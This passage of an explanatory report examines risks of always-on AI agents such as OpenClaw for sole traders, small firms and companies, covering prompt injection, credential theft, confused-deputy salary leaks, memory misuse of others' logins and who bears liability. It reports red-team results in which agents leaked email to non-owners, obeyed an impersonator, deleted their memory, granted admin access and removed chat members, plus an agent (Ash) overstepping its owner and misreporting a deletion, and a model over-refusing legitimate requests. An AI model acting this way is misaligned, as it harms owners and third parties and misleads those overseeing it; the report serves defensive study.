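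These demonstrations show that the leaks were possible, but not that criminals were using them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, OpenAI has stated that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become more serious. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this assessment because it sells the products at risk, but Willison also told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. The lack of reported thefts is some reassurance, but victims might not notice a theft, since a mailbox looks the same to its owner after someone copies it.

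### Stolen logins

An always-on agent has to stay logged in to work while its owner sleeps, so a thief can find useful passwords and tokens on its computer at any hour. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many OpenClaw users had left their agent's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, warned that an outsider could use a badly configured page to read every credential the agent held. The outsider could then message the owner's contacts in the owner's name and copy data in a way that looks like normal use. O'Reilly was not describing a particular theft.

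OpenClaw's *Security* states that a normal installation keeps the control page reachable only from the computer itself, although some other installations do not. OpenClaw also provides a command that checks for unsafe settings. Owners who keep the local-only default are much less exposed, but those who want to open the page from a phone have a reason to change it.

A theft is also hard to recognise afterwards. A valid login does not show which actions the owner authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes. Under the guide, a company's security team is supposed to check whom an agent is acting for. A sole trader has no such team, and if her agent uses her own login, the account's records may not distinguish her messages from the agent's or a thief's.

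Logins that expire limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If the plumber's agent has to log in again every evening, a thief cannot use yesterday's token, but the agent also stops each evening until she renews its access. A weekly login would interrupt her less but give a thief up to a week. Neither would help much against someone who copies the whole mailbox within an hour, or who still has access to the computer when she logs in again. For an agent she runs only on demand, expiring logins add almost no inconvenience, since she can log it out when the task ends.

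### Faulty add-ons

OpenClaw users can extend their agent with skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and sometimes code for a particular kind of task. *Agents Unleashed*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes dozens of skills in the standard installation and hundreds more in a public directory. Users contribute the skills in the directory, so the plumber might give a stranger's code access to her accounts.

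Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so the figure does not show how many skills stole or damaged anything. It also counts unused and popular skills equally.

An add-on, or skill, can do harm without an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists skills that silently break after a programmer reorganises the code. Suppose an update makes an invoicing skill read 3 April as 4 March. If the plumber asks an on-demand agent for overdue invoices, she may see at once that the list is too long. An always-on agent could chase customers a month early until one of them complained. The wrong dates might stay in the agent's memory even after she removed the skill.

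The plumber can limit the harm a bad add-on does by giving the agent its own accounts. It could have a separate login on the computer, a mailbox for enquiries and a calendar that holds only jobs. An add-on then couldn't directly reach her bank statements or family photographs. But customers would receive replies from an unfamiliar address, and she would have to copy over anything else the agent needed. The agent would also lose useful context. If she set aside a Thursday in her private calendar to work on her sister's boiler, the agent would still offer customers that day.

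### Runaway spending

An agent that cannot complete a step may keep retrying it. If its owner pays by the token, each attempt costs money even if the agent never buys anything. The delay formula can underestimate this cost because the record grows with each attempt.

Suppose an agent retries a failed step once a minute. It sends 20,000 tokens the first time and 1,000 more on each later attempt, at $2 per million tokens. The cost after n attempts is:

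(20,000n + 500n(n − 1)) × $2 ÷ 1,000,000

The owner owes about $6 after one hour, or 60 attempts, and about $249 after eight hours, or 480 attempts, so a delay eight times as long costs about 42 times as much. Caching and compaction would often lower the real bill, but a loop that would cost a few dollars while she was watching could still become expensive overnight.

If she sets a spending cap of $10 a day that stops the agent, the loop in this example ends after about an hour and a half. But the cost of answering customers counts toward the same cap, so on a busy day the agent may stop before it has answered all of them.

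Purchases need their own limit, since a cap on model use does not restrict what an agent can spend with a bank card. A $100 prepaid card limits the loss to $100 but also prevents the agent from buying a $150 part. Willison similarly recommends that programmers let an agent see only logins for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief who steals one can do little damage. A sole trader cannot always follow this advice, because her agent's job may require access to the real account.

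### When one person has every role

A plumber who runs an agent alone writes its instructions, answers its permission prompts and installs its updates. She also bears the losses from its mistakes, so she has a strong reason to be careful. But she knows what she meant by an instruction, which makes it harder for her to see that someone else could read it differently. She can maintain the agent only after finishing her paid work, so she may not install an update or read a warning for days.

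The plumber works alone, so he or she has no colleague who might ask why the firm was offering everyone the same Thursday, and a customer may be the first to notice. Boyd's wife also received the unwanted messages, and an error that reaches family is likely to be noticed quickly. A stranger who receives an odd quote may hire someone else, and the plumber never learns why.

Many people who work for themselves also mix private and business accounts. The plumber's mailbox holds customer disputes, bank statements and messages from her sister. It also receives password resets for her other accounts, so someone who controls the mailbox may be able to take over those accounts too. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent with messaging access can by default send messages across different conversations and services. Unless she restricts this, an agent she uses for both work and family could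 send something private to a customer.

Working alone also removes some risks. Jin and colleagues note that the severity of OpenClaw's risks depends partly on whether several people share it, since another user of the same agent can cause harm. Only the plumber is entitled to instruct her agent, so an order from anyone else is a warning sign. The agent has no colleagues' mail to leak, although it does hold her customers' details.

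The plumber can also stop everything without asking anyone, as long as she has a method that works when she is away from the machine, which Yue lacked. Many mail services let an owner withdraw a program's access in the account settings. She can usually do this on a phone, and it works even if the agent ignores her instructions. She could try this before connecting the agent to her real mailbox, and show her sister how to do it in case something goes wrong while the plumber is on a plane.

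## What changes when several people share an agent

A plumber who works alone can treat anyone else's orders to her agent as a warning sign. A furniture workshop with twelve employees and one agent in the company chat cannot use that rule, because all twelve are allowed to give the agent work. The owner, the bookkeeper and the apprentice have different rights to see salaries, spend money and make promises to customers, but the agent has one memory and one set of logins for all of them.

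### The apprentice and the payroll file

The owner gave the agent's account access to the payroll file so it could prepare a monthly wage summary for the bookkeeper. The apprentice cannot open that file himself. One morning he asks the agent what the workshop pays its cabinetmakers, because he is wondering whether to stay in the trade.

The chat program confirms that he works for the company and passes on his question. The model requests a search of the company's files. The request comes from the agent's account, which is allowed to read the payroll file, so the file store returns the file. The model's reply includes both cabinetmakers' salaries, $46,000 and $52,000 a year. Nobody attacked the agent, and every check worked as designed. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy because it uses one person's authority on behalf of another.

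The file store is the right place to stop this, but it has to check the apprentice's rights instead of the agent's. To allow that, the program around the model can open the file with his login or send his identity with the request. The store then denies access, so the model never receives the figures and can't reveal them. Checking his message wouldn't prevent the leak, because he is allowed to ask questions. Checking the finished answer happens after the model has read the figures, and it works only if the check takes into account that he should not have them.

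Approval settings don't solve the problem. If the permission prompt goes to the apprentice, he will approve his own request. An automatic check that looks for dangerous actions may also allow the request, since the agent only reads a file.

The agent's memory can also bypass the file store's restrictions. If the agent prepared the wage summary on Friday and saved the figures in its notes, it can use them to answer the apprentice on Monday without opening the file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one member's crystallography methods in shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary reveals that member's unpublished work. Notes therefore need the same restrictions as the files they came from.

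Even if the owner lets the agent give out only averages, they can reveal individual salaries. The two cabinetmakers earn $49,000 on average, so the one who earns $46,000 can work out that her colleague earns $52,000 (2 × 49,000 − 46,000). The owner could instead give the agent a file that contains the hourly labour cost she uses for quotes but no salaries. The agent then couldn't answer the apprentice's question, and the owner would have to produce the wage summary another way.

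An always-on agent makes access harder to control because it starts some work without being asked. When a heartbeat at night leads it to compare overtime with wages, there is no requesting employee whose permissions the file store can check. The agent has to use its own account, so keeping the wage data private depends on whether it sends the result to the bookkeeper in a private message or posts it in the company chat. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which an agent announced that it would reply silently by email while posting that reply in a public channel.

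### How well models tell people apart

If the file store checks only the agent's rights, the model has to decide what it may tell each person. Its training does little to prepare it for this, because models learn from conversations with a single user, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The interfaces they tested have one slot for the user's words, so a program that serves several people has to put all their messages there with names attached, and the model processes the apprentice's name as more text.

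Researchers tested 26 models in invented organisations. In one test, the agent guarded confidential information such as a salary database. An HR director could ask for total salary spending, but an engineer who asked about possible pay cuts was not entitled to an answer. Some simulated employees falsely claimed to be authorised. The researchers scored each model out of 100 for avoiding unauthorised disclosure and for helping people who were entitled to an answer.

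| Model | Avoiding unauthorised disclosure | Helping authorised people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it failed to help many people who made legitimate requests. A bookkeeper who cannot get the wage summary may ask the owner to loosen the agent's rules. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a firm can sometimes avoid both problems.

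Protection also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. If the workshop's owner asked her agent a forbidden question from the apprentice's account and it refused, she would still know little about how it would respond after he had asked in several ways.

People who share an agent can also give it conflicting instructions. One partner in a bakery might tell the agent to offer regular customers 10% off, and an hour later the other might tell it to stop all discounts. In a similar test by Yang and colleagues, a chief executive ordered work on a product to stop while an engineer asked for it to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly carried out 94.2% of requests when the instructions agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted.

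The test had a correct answer because the chief executive outranked the engineer. The bakery's partners are equals, so a better model would not settle their disagreement. They could agree that one of them decides prices and the other decides orders from suppliers, and record this in the agent's settings. They could also require both to approve any price change, which would be safer but leave customers waiting whenever one partner was away. Yang and colleagues themselves warn against treating seniority as the rule and would base authority on ownership, delegation and consent.

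Another model played the employees in the salary test, and real colleagues may be less persistent. The researchers still conclude that leaks under social pressure are a reason to put authorisation checks outside the model. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes that a shared agent must refuse any action that reveals private information to an unauthorised user or lets someone override a person with more authority, however useful the action is to everyone else. At the workshop, the agent would have to refuse the apprentice even if his question was part of preparing a quote.

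### Someone else's login in the agent's memory

A shared agent can also act in the wrong person's account. If the apprentice asks it to order sandpaper from a supplier where he has no account, and its memory holds the owner's login, it may place the order as the owner and charge her card.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often an agent with a shared memory retrieves another user's login. The study used AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, mail and payment accounts, and put 763 logins from its 99 users into one memory. For each task, the agent received the five notes that best matched the request. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks needed, those notes included another user's login.

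The agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek's model used them in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes read like facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in none of 30 tasks. The presence of a stranger's password in an agent's memory is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent will use it.

The researchers then built a worst case. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and varied only how the memory worded it. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks with each wording, for 245 runs per row.

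| How the memory presented the other person's login | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|
| As one of the user's own records, with no owner named | 209 |
| The same record, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 116 |
| The tagged record, with a warning that some sessions were for other people | 47 |
| As a note about an earlier session, with no owner named | 60 |
| The same note, beginning with the owner's name | 1 |

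With the unnamed record, the agents changed the other person's account in 75 of the 245 runs. That count excludes many other runs in which they only read that person's mail. In one run, an agent ignored the owner's tag and used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds it had been told to buy, yet it passed all nine of AppWorld's checks for the task. A firm that judges its agent by whether the goods arrive would also miss this error.

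In tests by So and colleagues, putting the owner's name at the start of each saved login took little effort and greatly reduced misuse. But when the memory gave the wrong name, much of the misuse returned, so the name has to come from a verified login and not from the model's guess. With owners named, each model also completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained only correct logins. The researchers recommend naming owners as a second layer behind access control. In their tests, only a separate memory for each user kept other people's logins out of the agent's notes altogether.

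### OpenClaw's trust rules

OpenClaw's documentation is unusually explicit about these limits. Its rules apply to a gateway, the program that connects the model to chats, tools and stored conversations. One gateway can run several agents.

In May 2026, OpenClaw described itself as a personal assistant and assumed one trusted operator for each gateway. But it allowed a company team to share an agent if all the users trusted one another and the agent did only business work. The team was supposed to give the agent its own machine and accounts.

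By July OpenClaw had included that exception in its general rule, which defined the circle of trust as "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other". The same month, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* advised anyone hosting users or organisations outside a common circle of trust to run a complete, separate installation for each. The September version, OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, keeps both rules. The wording became more favourable to teams over these months, but the basic condition did not change, since the May documentation already told people who did not trust one another to use separate gateways.

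Under OpenClaw's rule, the workshop is one team only if all twelve employees may see and do everything the agent can, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools. The employees would probably say that they trust each other. They share keys and equipment, and none of them expects a colleague to sabotage the business. But trust is not enough to meet the rule, since even a trustworthy apprentice has no right to see the payroll file.

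Session labels help keep conversations separate, but they don't stop people from reading each other's. OpenClaw gives each conversation a label, which it uses to select the record to send to the model when a new message arrives. If each employee has a separate label, the apprentice's questions don't normally appear in the owner's conversation.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent that runs outside a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) can by default search every conversation on the gateway, including other users'. If the owner discusses a pay rise with the agent on Tuesday, and the apprentice asks in his own conversation on Wednesday whether anyone has mentioned pay, the agent can find Tuesday's discussion and repeat it to him. The owner can restrict each agent to its own sessions, which helps privacy, but every employee can still have the agent use the same tools, files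 and logins. OpenClaw's named roles also limit what each colleague's connection can do, though the documentation treats them as aids to collaboration, not as protection from a hostile colleague.

The owner's safer choice is to install a second agent for payroll on its own gateway, and let only herself and the bookkeeper use it. She would then have two installations to update and two sets of logins to manage, and the workshop's main agent could not help with questions about labour costs.

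Both installations can run on one computer. OpenClaw has an experimental command that creates them as separate containers, which are sealed-off environments with their own data and logins. Whoever administers the computer can still read everything in them. If an employee does that job, the owner has to trust that person with the payroll as well.

Some companies go further and separate every user. *[Deep Dive] From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a system on Amazon's cloud that gives each user a container, a workspace and a password store. This prevents one employee's agent from using another's login. It also removes the common memory that makes a shared agent convenient, and somebody has to build and maintain the system.

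### The Agents of Chaos study

*Agents of Chaos* reports what happened when people other than the owner gave AI agents instructions. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each with one owner and its own virtual machine. The agents ran day and night, had email accounts and long-term memory, and could run any command. They talked to people through Discord, a group chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

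Several of the failures resemble what could happen in an office:

- A researcher who did not own an agent claimed to be in a hurry and asked it for a list of recent emails. It supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages.
- An agent refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's mail. When the same person asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The researchers had invented these details for the test.
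- A researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed this in the channel where they had been talking, but accepted him as the owner in a new private channel. On his orders it deleted its memory and instruction files and gave him administrative access.
- Another researcher persuaded an agent to follow a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. He later added a list of banned members, and the agent removed people from the chat server.

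An agent's refusal can be misleading, as the Social Security number example shows. The workshop's agent might refuse to say what one cabinetmaker earns, then forward the whole wage summary when someone asks for "last month's email to the bookkeeper".

In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its whole email set-up, with her approval but without asking its owner, and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to restore the agent's access to mail by hand.

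Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable record of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. A shared agent needs that record even more, because its users include the owner, colleagues with partial rights, customers and strangers.

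The agents also resisted many attempts. They rejected instructions hidden in images and coded text, refused to forge an email's sender, and would not alter stored messages. One agent warned another that a researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them, and the second agent became more cautious.

The study's participants were deliberately looking for failures, and a single success was enough to show that a weakness existed. They did not count every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate from their cases how often a normal colleague would get private mail out of an agent. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful firm would give them.

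Because each agent had one owner, the study did not directly test an agent shared within a firm. Controlling access is harder in some ways when colleagues share an agent. An outsider has no right to any of the owner's mail, but an apprentice may be allowed to read the delivery schedule and not the payroll, and both may be in the same mailbox. Sharing an agent with colleagues is also safer in some ways, since they rarely try to break it and can lose their jobs if they do.

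The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which are older than some of the models in the salary test. The later results from Yang and colleagues suggest that newer models still leak information and struggle with conflicting orders. But that study used simulated employees and no live mailboxes, so it does not show whether a current agent would fall for the changed display name.

### What an organisation can do that one person cannot

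A larger organisation has people whose job includes preventing these failures. An administrator can block all agents from opening payroll, even if an employee later approves it. If the organisation keeps backups that the agent cannot alter, a deleted folder causes only a delay. But with central control, one mistake affects everyone. If the administrator accidentally connects the payroll folder to the shared agent, every employee can ask the agent about its contents that same morning.

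Logs help an organisation find such mistakes if they record who made each request and somebody reads them. A log that lists only the agent's account would show that the agent opened the payroll file at 9:14, but not that the apprentice had asked it a question at 9:13.

An organisation can also require a second person to approve payments. If two people independently made mistakes at the 24.2% rate that Hossain and colleagues found with the clearest prompts, both would approve a harmful request about 6% of the time (0.242²). But approvers are seldom independent. Both may read the same misleading summary from the agent, and each may assume the other has checked the bank details.

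Two agents in *Agents of Chaos* made a similar error. An email told them that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, and both agents checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts in question. They were right that the email was false, but their agreement added no evidence because both relied on the same source. A second approver should therefore compare the payment with the supplier's original invoice. This takes a few minutes per payment, so a small firm might require it only for payments above $500.

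Another safeguard is to give the agent its own identity, as OpenAI does with its specialist dots, instead of having it work under an employee's name. The organisation can then see which messages the agent sent, limit its account to the job, and close that account without locking anyone out. But the apprentice got the salary figures because the agent used its own account. The file store still has to check which person is asking, so that people get only the files they are allowed to see.

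But an agent that serves two hundred people has access to more files and logins than one that serves a plumber, and more people can send it text. Responsibility is also harder to assign. After Ash reset its email, Shapira and colleagues could assign responsibility to the researcher who asked for the reset, the owner who had not limited Ash's access, the developers of the software or the company that trained the model. Sharing also creates a practical problem beyond the legal question of who pays, because each employee can assume that someone else is supervising the agent. A firm can name one person to look after it, but this takes some of that person's time every week, and the firm still needs a substitute for holidays.

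### Personal agents on company accounts

An employee can create many of the same risks without any decision by the firm. Suppose the workshop's designer uses a personal agent at home and connects it to her work mailbox so it can prepare her for meetings. The agent isn't shared, since only she instructs it, but it now holds the workshop's quotes and customers' addresses. The workshop did not set it up and cannot read its logs or turn it off.

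The owner can cut the agent's access to the mailbox if she knows about it, but she cannot remove from its memory what it has already read. At launch, dots had the same limit. If the designer leaves for a competitor, she may take two years of the workshop's prices with her in her agent's memory, even if she never copied a file.

Company information can also leak when the designer uses the same agent for personal tasks. OpenClaw warns that mixing personal and company identities on one installation removes the separation between them. It tells teams to keep a business agent away from personal Apple and Google accounts and personal password managers. An agent that plans the designer's holiday and answers her work mail could send a customer's drawing to her travel agent.

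If the owner banned personal agents, employees who follow the rules would stop using them, but others might continue in secret. She could instead offer staff agents on company accounts and let them connect these to their work calendars but not their full mailboxes. She would pay for each agent, and employees would lose some of the help that made them want a personal one. It is unclear how many employees connect personal agents to company accounts, because the surveys of AI use in small firms do not cover this.

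### The same mistake in three settings

A small firm may seem the worst placed of all, because its staff share access as they would in a large company but it has nobody to manage that access. To test this, suppose an agent tidying files on a Friday evening mistakes a current folder for an old copy and deletes it.

| | Private person | Four-person bakery | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What disappears | Tax papers and family photographs | Weekend orders and recipes | The working files of a department of 200 |
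| Who is likely to notice | The owner, perhaps weeks later | Whoever opens the shop on Saturday | An employee or a monitoring system |
| Who can stop the agent | The owner | Perhaps only the partner who set it up | An administrator on call |
| How the files come back | From a personal backup, if there is one | From a backup, if someone arranged it | From the company's regular backups |

All four people at the bakery can start the agent, but perhaps only one knows how to stop it, and she may be on a flight. By contrast, a private person can switch off an agent that he set up himself, and a large company has several people who can do it.

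Harm, measured in working time, is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours each one loses. Suppose the private person spends six hours replacing documents, each of the bakery's four people loses ten hours because there is no backup, and each of the company's 200 employees loses only one hour because the company restores everything quickly.

| | People affected | Hours lost by each | Total hours lost |
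|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Four-person bakery | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Large company | 200 | 1 | 200 |

On these invented figures, the bakery loses the most hours per person and the company loses the most in total, but the ranking depends on who has a working backup. If the bakery had one and restored its files in an hour, each person there would lose no more than an employee of the company. If the company's backup failed and each employee lost ten hours, the total would be 2,000 hours. A firm's size matters less than having someone who has arranged a backup and can stop the agent, though a large company is more likely to employ such a person.

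Small firms also have advantages. Four people who work in one room will soon tell each other about a missing folder, while in a company of thousands an agent can annoy one department for weeks before another hears of it. The bakery's partners know exactly who may change a price or see the wages, even if they have never written it down, whereas a large company may have hundreds of agents and no complete list of who set them up.

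There is little direct evidence. The OpenClaw rules and the experiments with other people's requests support the idea that sharing an agent creates new risks. But none of these experiments compared firms of different sizes, and the surveys of small businesses don't record whether employees share an agent or who maintains it. The claim is plausible for a small firm with broad shared access, no tested backup and only one person who understands the system, but nobody has shown that it holds for small firms in general.

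The bakery can also avoid much of the problem by giving each of the four people a separate agent with its own logins and memory. Assistants could not get wage records through their own agents, because only a partner's agent could open them. However, the bakery would have to pay for and update four agents, and a partner who told her agent about a customer's nut allergy would have to tell the others herself.

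## Who pays for an agent's mistake

An agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so any loss it causes falls on a person or a company. If an agent buys a $400 printer when its user wanted one under $150, makes a wrong promise to a customer, or deletes a folder of records, the operator usually bears the loss first, then has to show that a bank, a shop, the agent's maker or an insurer should cover it. Who pays depends partly on whether the operator is a private person, a sole trader like the plumber, or a limited company, as the furniture workshop might be.

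### An unwanted purchase from a personal account

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much a consumer loses when someone takes money electronically from her bank account without authority. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains the limits for a stolen card or login. She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the theft, she loses at most $500. After those 60 days, she is liable without limit for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented, until she reports the theft.

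Suppose a bank customer learns on Monday that a thief has her login. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. If a report by Wednesday would have stopped Thursday's transfer, she loses $500 of the $700.

These limits may not help her with the printer, because she gave the agent her login herself. Under the official comments in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, a customer who lets someone else use her card or login is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave. She remains liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The law firm Goodwin considers the matter largely settled, writing in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that a user who hands her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what follows.

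The rule on shared logins applies to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so a customer could argue that the rule doesn't cover her agent. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer starts it, so the bank could reply that the agent was her tool and she made the payment herself. If OpenAI runs the agent, the bank could also argue that she gave her login to OpenAI.

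Lawyers and banks disagree about who will have to pay for agents' mistakes. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open and notes that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Financial services lawyers expect the dispute to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

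She has a stronger claim if a thief copies her login from the agent's computer, because she never gave the thief access. Benton adds that a bank can't use her carelessness to increase her share of the loss. Her claim is less clear if text planted by a stranger leads the agent to send the money, because the stranger never had her login.

If she paid by credit card, US law limits her loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the big card networks generally waive even that. But as with a bank account, a purchase by her own agent may count as authorised, so the limit may not protect her. She can separately dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that the shop usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds. If the printer is exactly the one the agent ordered, her claim is weak and she depends on the shop's returns policy.

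Private buyers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether or not the agent had permission to buy. They may have to pay the return postage. Exceptions include flights and made-to-order goods.

### The same purchase from a business account

Regulation E covers only accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover the plumber's business account, even though she is a private individual. Payments that she or the workshop orders from a business bank account generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if nobody authorised it.

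Suppose the plumber's bank requires a password and a code, and her agent, which can supply both, sends $4,000 to the wrong supplier. The bank followed the procedure, so she has to ask the supplier to return the money. Article 4A has an exception for customers who can prove that a fraud came neither from anyone they trusted with payments nor from information taken from a source they controlled. If a thief copied the login from her computer, she probably could not use that exception.

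| US account | If a thief makes the payment | If the operator's agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bank account | $50, $500 or more, depending on when the customer reports it | Probably the customer's loss |
| Personal credit card | At most $50 | Probably the customer's loss, unless a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| Business bank account | Often the whole amount, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | The business's loss |
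| Business credit card | At most $50, though a firm with ten or more employee cards may have agreed to more | The business's loss, unless the seller takes the goods back |

The UK treats very small firms more like private people. Under its Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund all but the first £35 of an unauthorised payment, and it cannot contract out of this for a firm with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. In the EU, the customer normally bears up to €50 of the loss, and each country decides whether its smallest firms get the same protection as consumers. Shared logins remain a problem under both systems, because a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the agreed way, and a customer who was grossly negligent with their login can lose the whole amount.

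### The banks' new terms

Several US banks responded to agents in the autumn of 2026 by blocking them or making customers responsible for them. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refused to let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials. Wells Fargo still allows agents, but at the customer's risk. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November the bank may treat requests through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

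The Wells Fargo terms also require customers to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof of this and show it to the bank on request. *Bankerna*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, describes this rule and reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway. The terms make the customer liable until the bank has been told, so the plumber should disconnect the agent, notify her bank and save both confirmations.

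A contract can't remove all of a consumer's protection. Realtid reports that under Citi's new terms, customers bear the loss even if an AI tool leaks their login or is hacked. But according to Benton, a bank's agreement cannot make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. Citi's term is therefore open to challenge when a thief empties a personal account. It is more likely to hold when the customer's own agent misunderstood her, because the transfer may count as authorised.

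Retailers are making similar changes. Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). In September, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles for agents' purchases. The banks consider the current allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

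### A wrong promise to a customer

If the plumber's agent offers a customer Thursday at $120 and the customer accepts while the plumber is asleep, the plumber and the customer can have a contract. Most US states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes. It also allows a contract between a program and a person. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also applies in New York, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

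A contract clearly does not need a human on both sides at the moment of agreement, but the law is less settled on what happens when an agent invents a term its operator never allowed. The drafters in 1999 mostly had in mind programs that followed fixed rules. The plumber could argue that the offer of a free boiler was never hers. The customer could answer that the plumber chose to let the agent write in her name, just as an employer can be bound by an employee who seems to have authority.

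Section 10 of the act, which covers errors, mainly protects the human customer. Suppose a customer asks the plumber's agent for ten radiators when he meant one. He can withdraw from the order if the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as he reports it promptly and returns anything he received without having benefited from it. Having the agent repeat each order and ask for confirmation gives the customer that chance, so it also protects the plumber.

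The plumber has no such right when her own agent gets a price wrong. She has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, under which a court may release her if the customer knew or should have known about the error. An offer to fit an $8,000 boiler for $80 is an obvious mistake, but $7,200 looks like a discount, so she would probably have to honour that price or pay compensation.

The same law applies to a private person whose agent sells her old piano for $200 instead of $2,000. The workshop agent's promise binds the company but normally not its owner.

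### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A customer can sometimes recover money even when the promised terms are not part of a contract. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

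British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled in favor of Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

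The decision binds no other court, in Canada or elsewhere, but its reasoning fits a small firm fairly well. The tribunal did not rely on the airline's size. Like an airline, a plumber deals with her customers commercially and expects them to believe what she writes. If her agent wrongly told a customer that his repair was under guarantee, and he turned down a cheaper plumber as a result, he could make the same kind of claim.

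*Moffatt* fits the four offers of Thursday less well. The claim in that case was for negligent misrepresentation, which concerns a false statement of fact, such as what an airline's policy is. An offer to come on Thursday is a promise about the future, so a customer who had to hire someone else would more naturally sue for breach of contract. The decision is also weaker support for a claim against a private person selling a piano, because the airline's duty came from a commercial relationship.

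### Deleted records

When an agent deletes files, the operator's most obvious claim is against the agent's maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier for some people. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

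Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, so the workshop cannot claim if it is a company. A private person can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of restoring it. If a recovery firm charges her €900 to restore her family photographs, she can ask the maker for that amount, but if she has a free backup, she may have no loss to claim.

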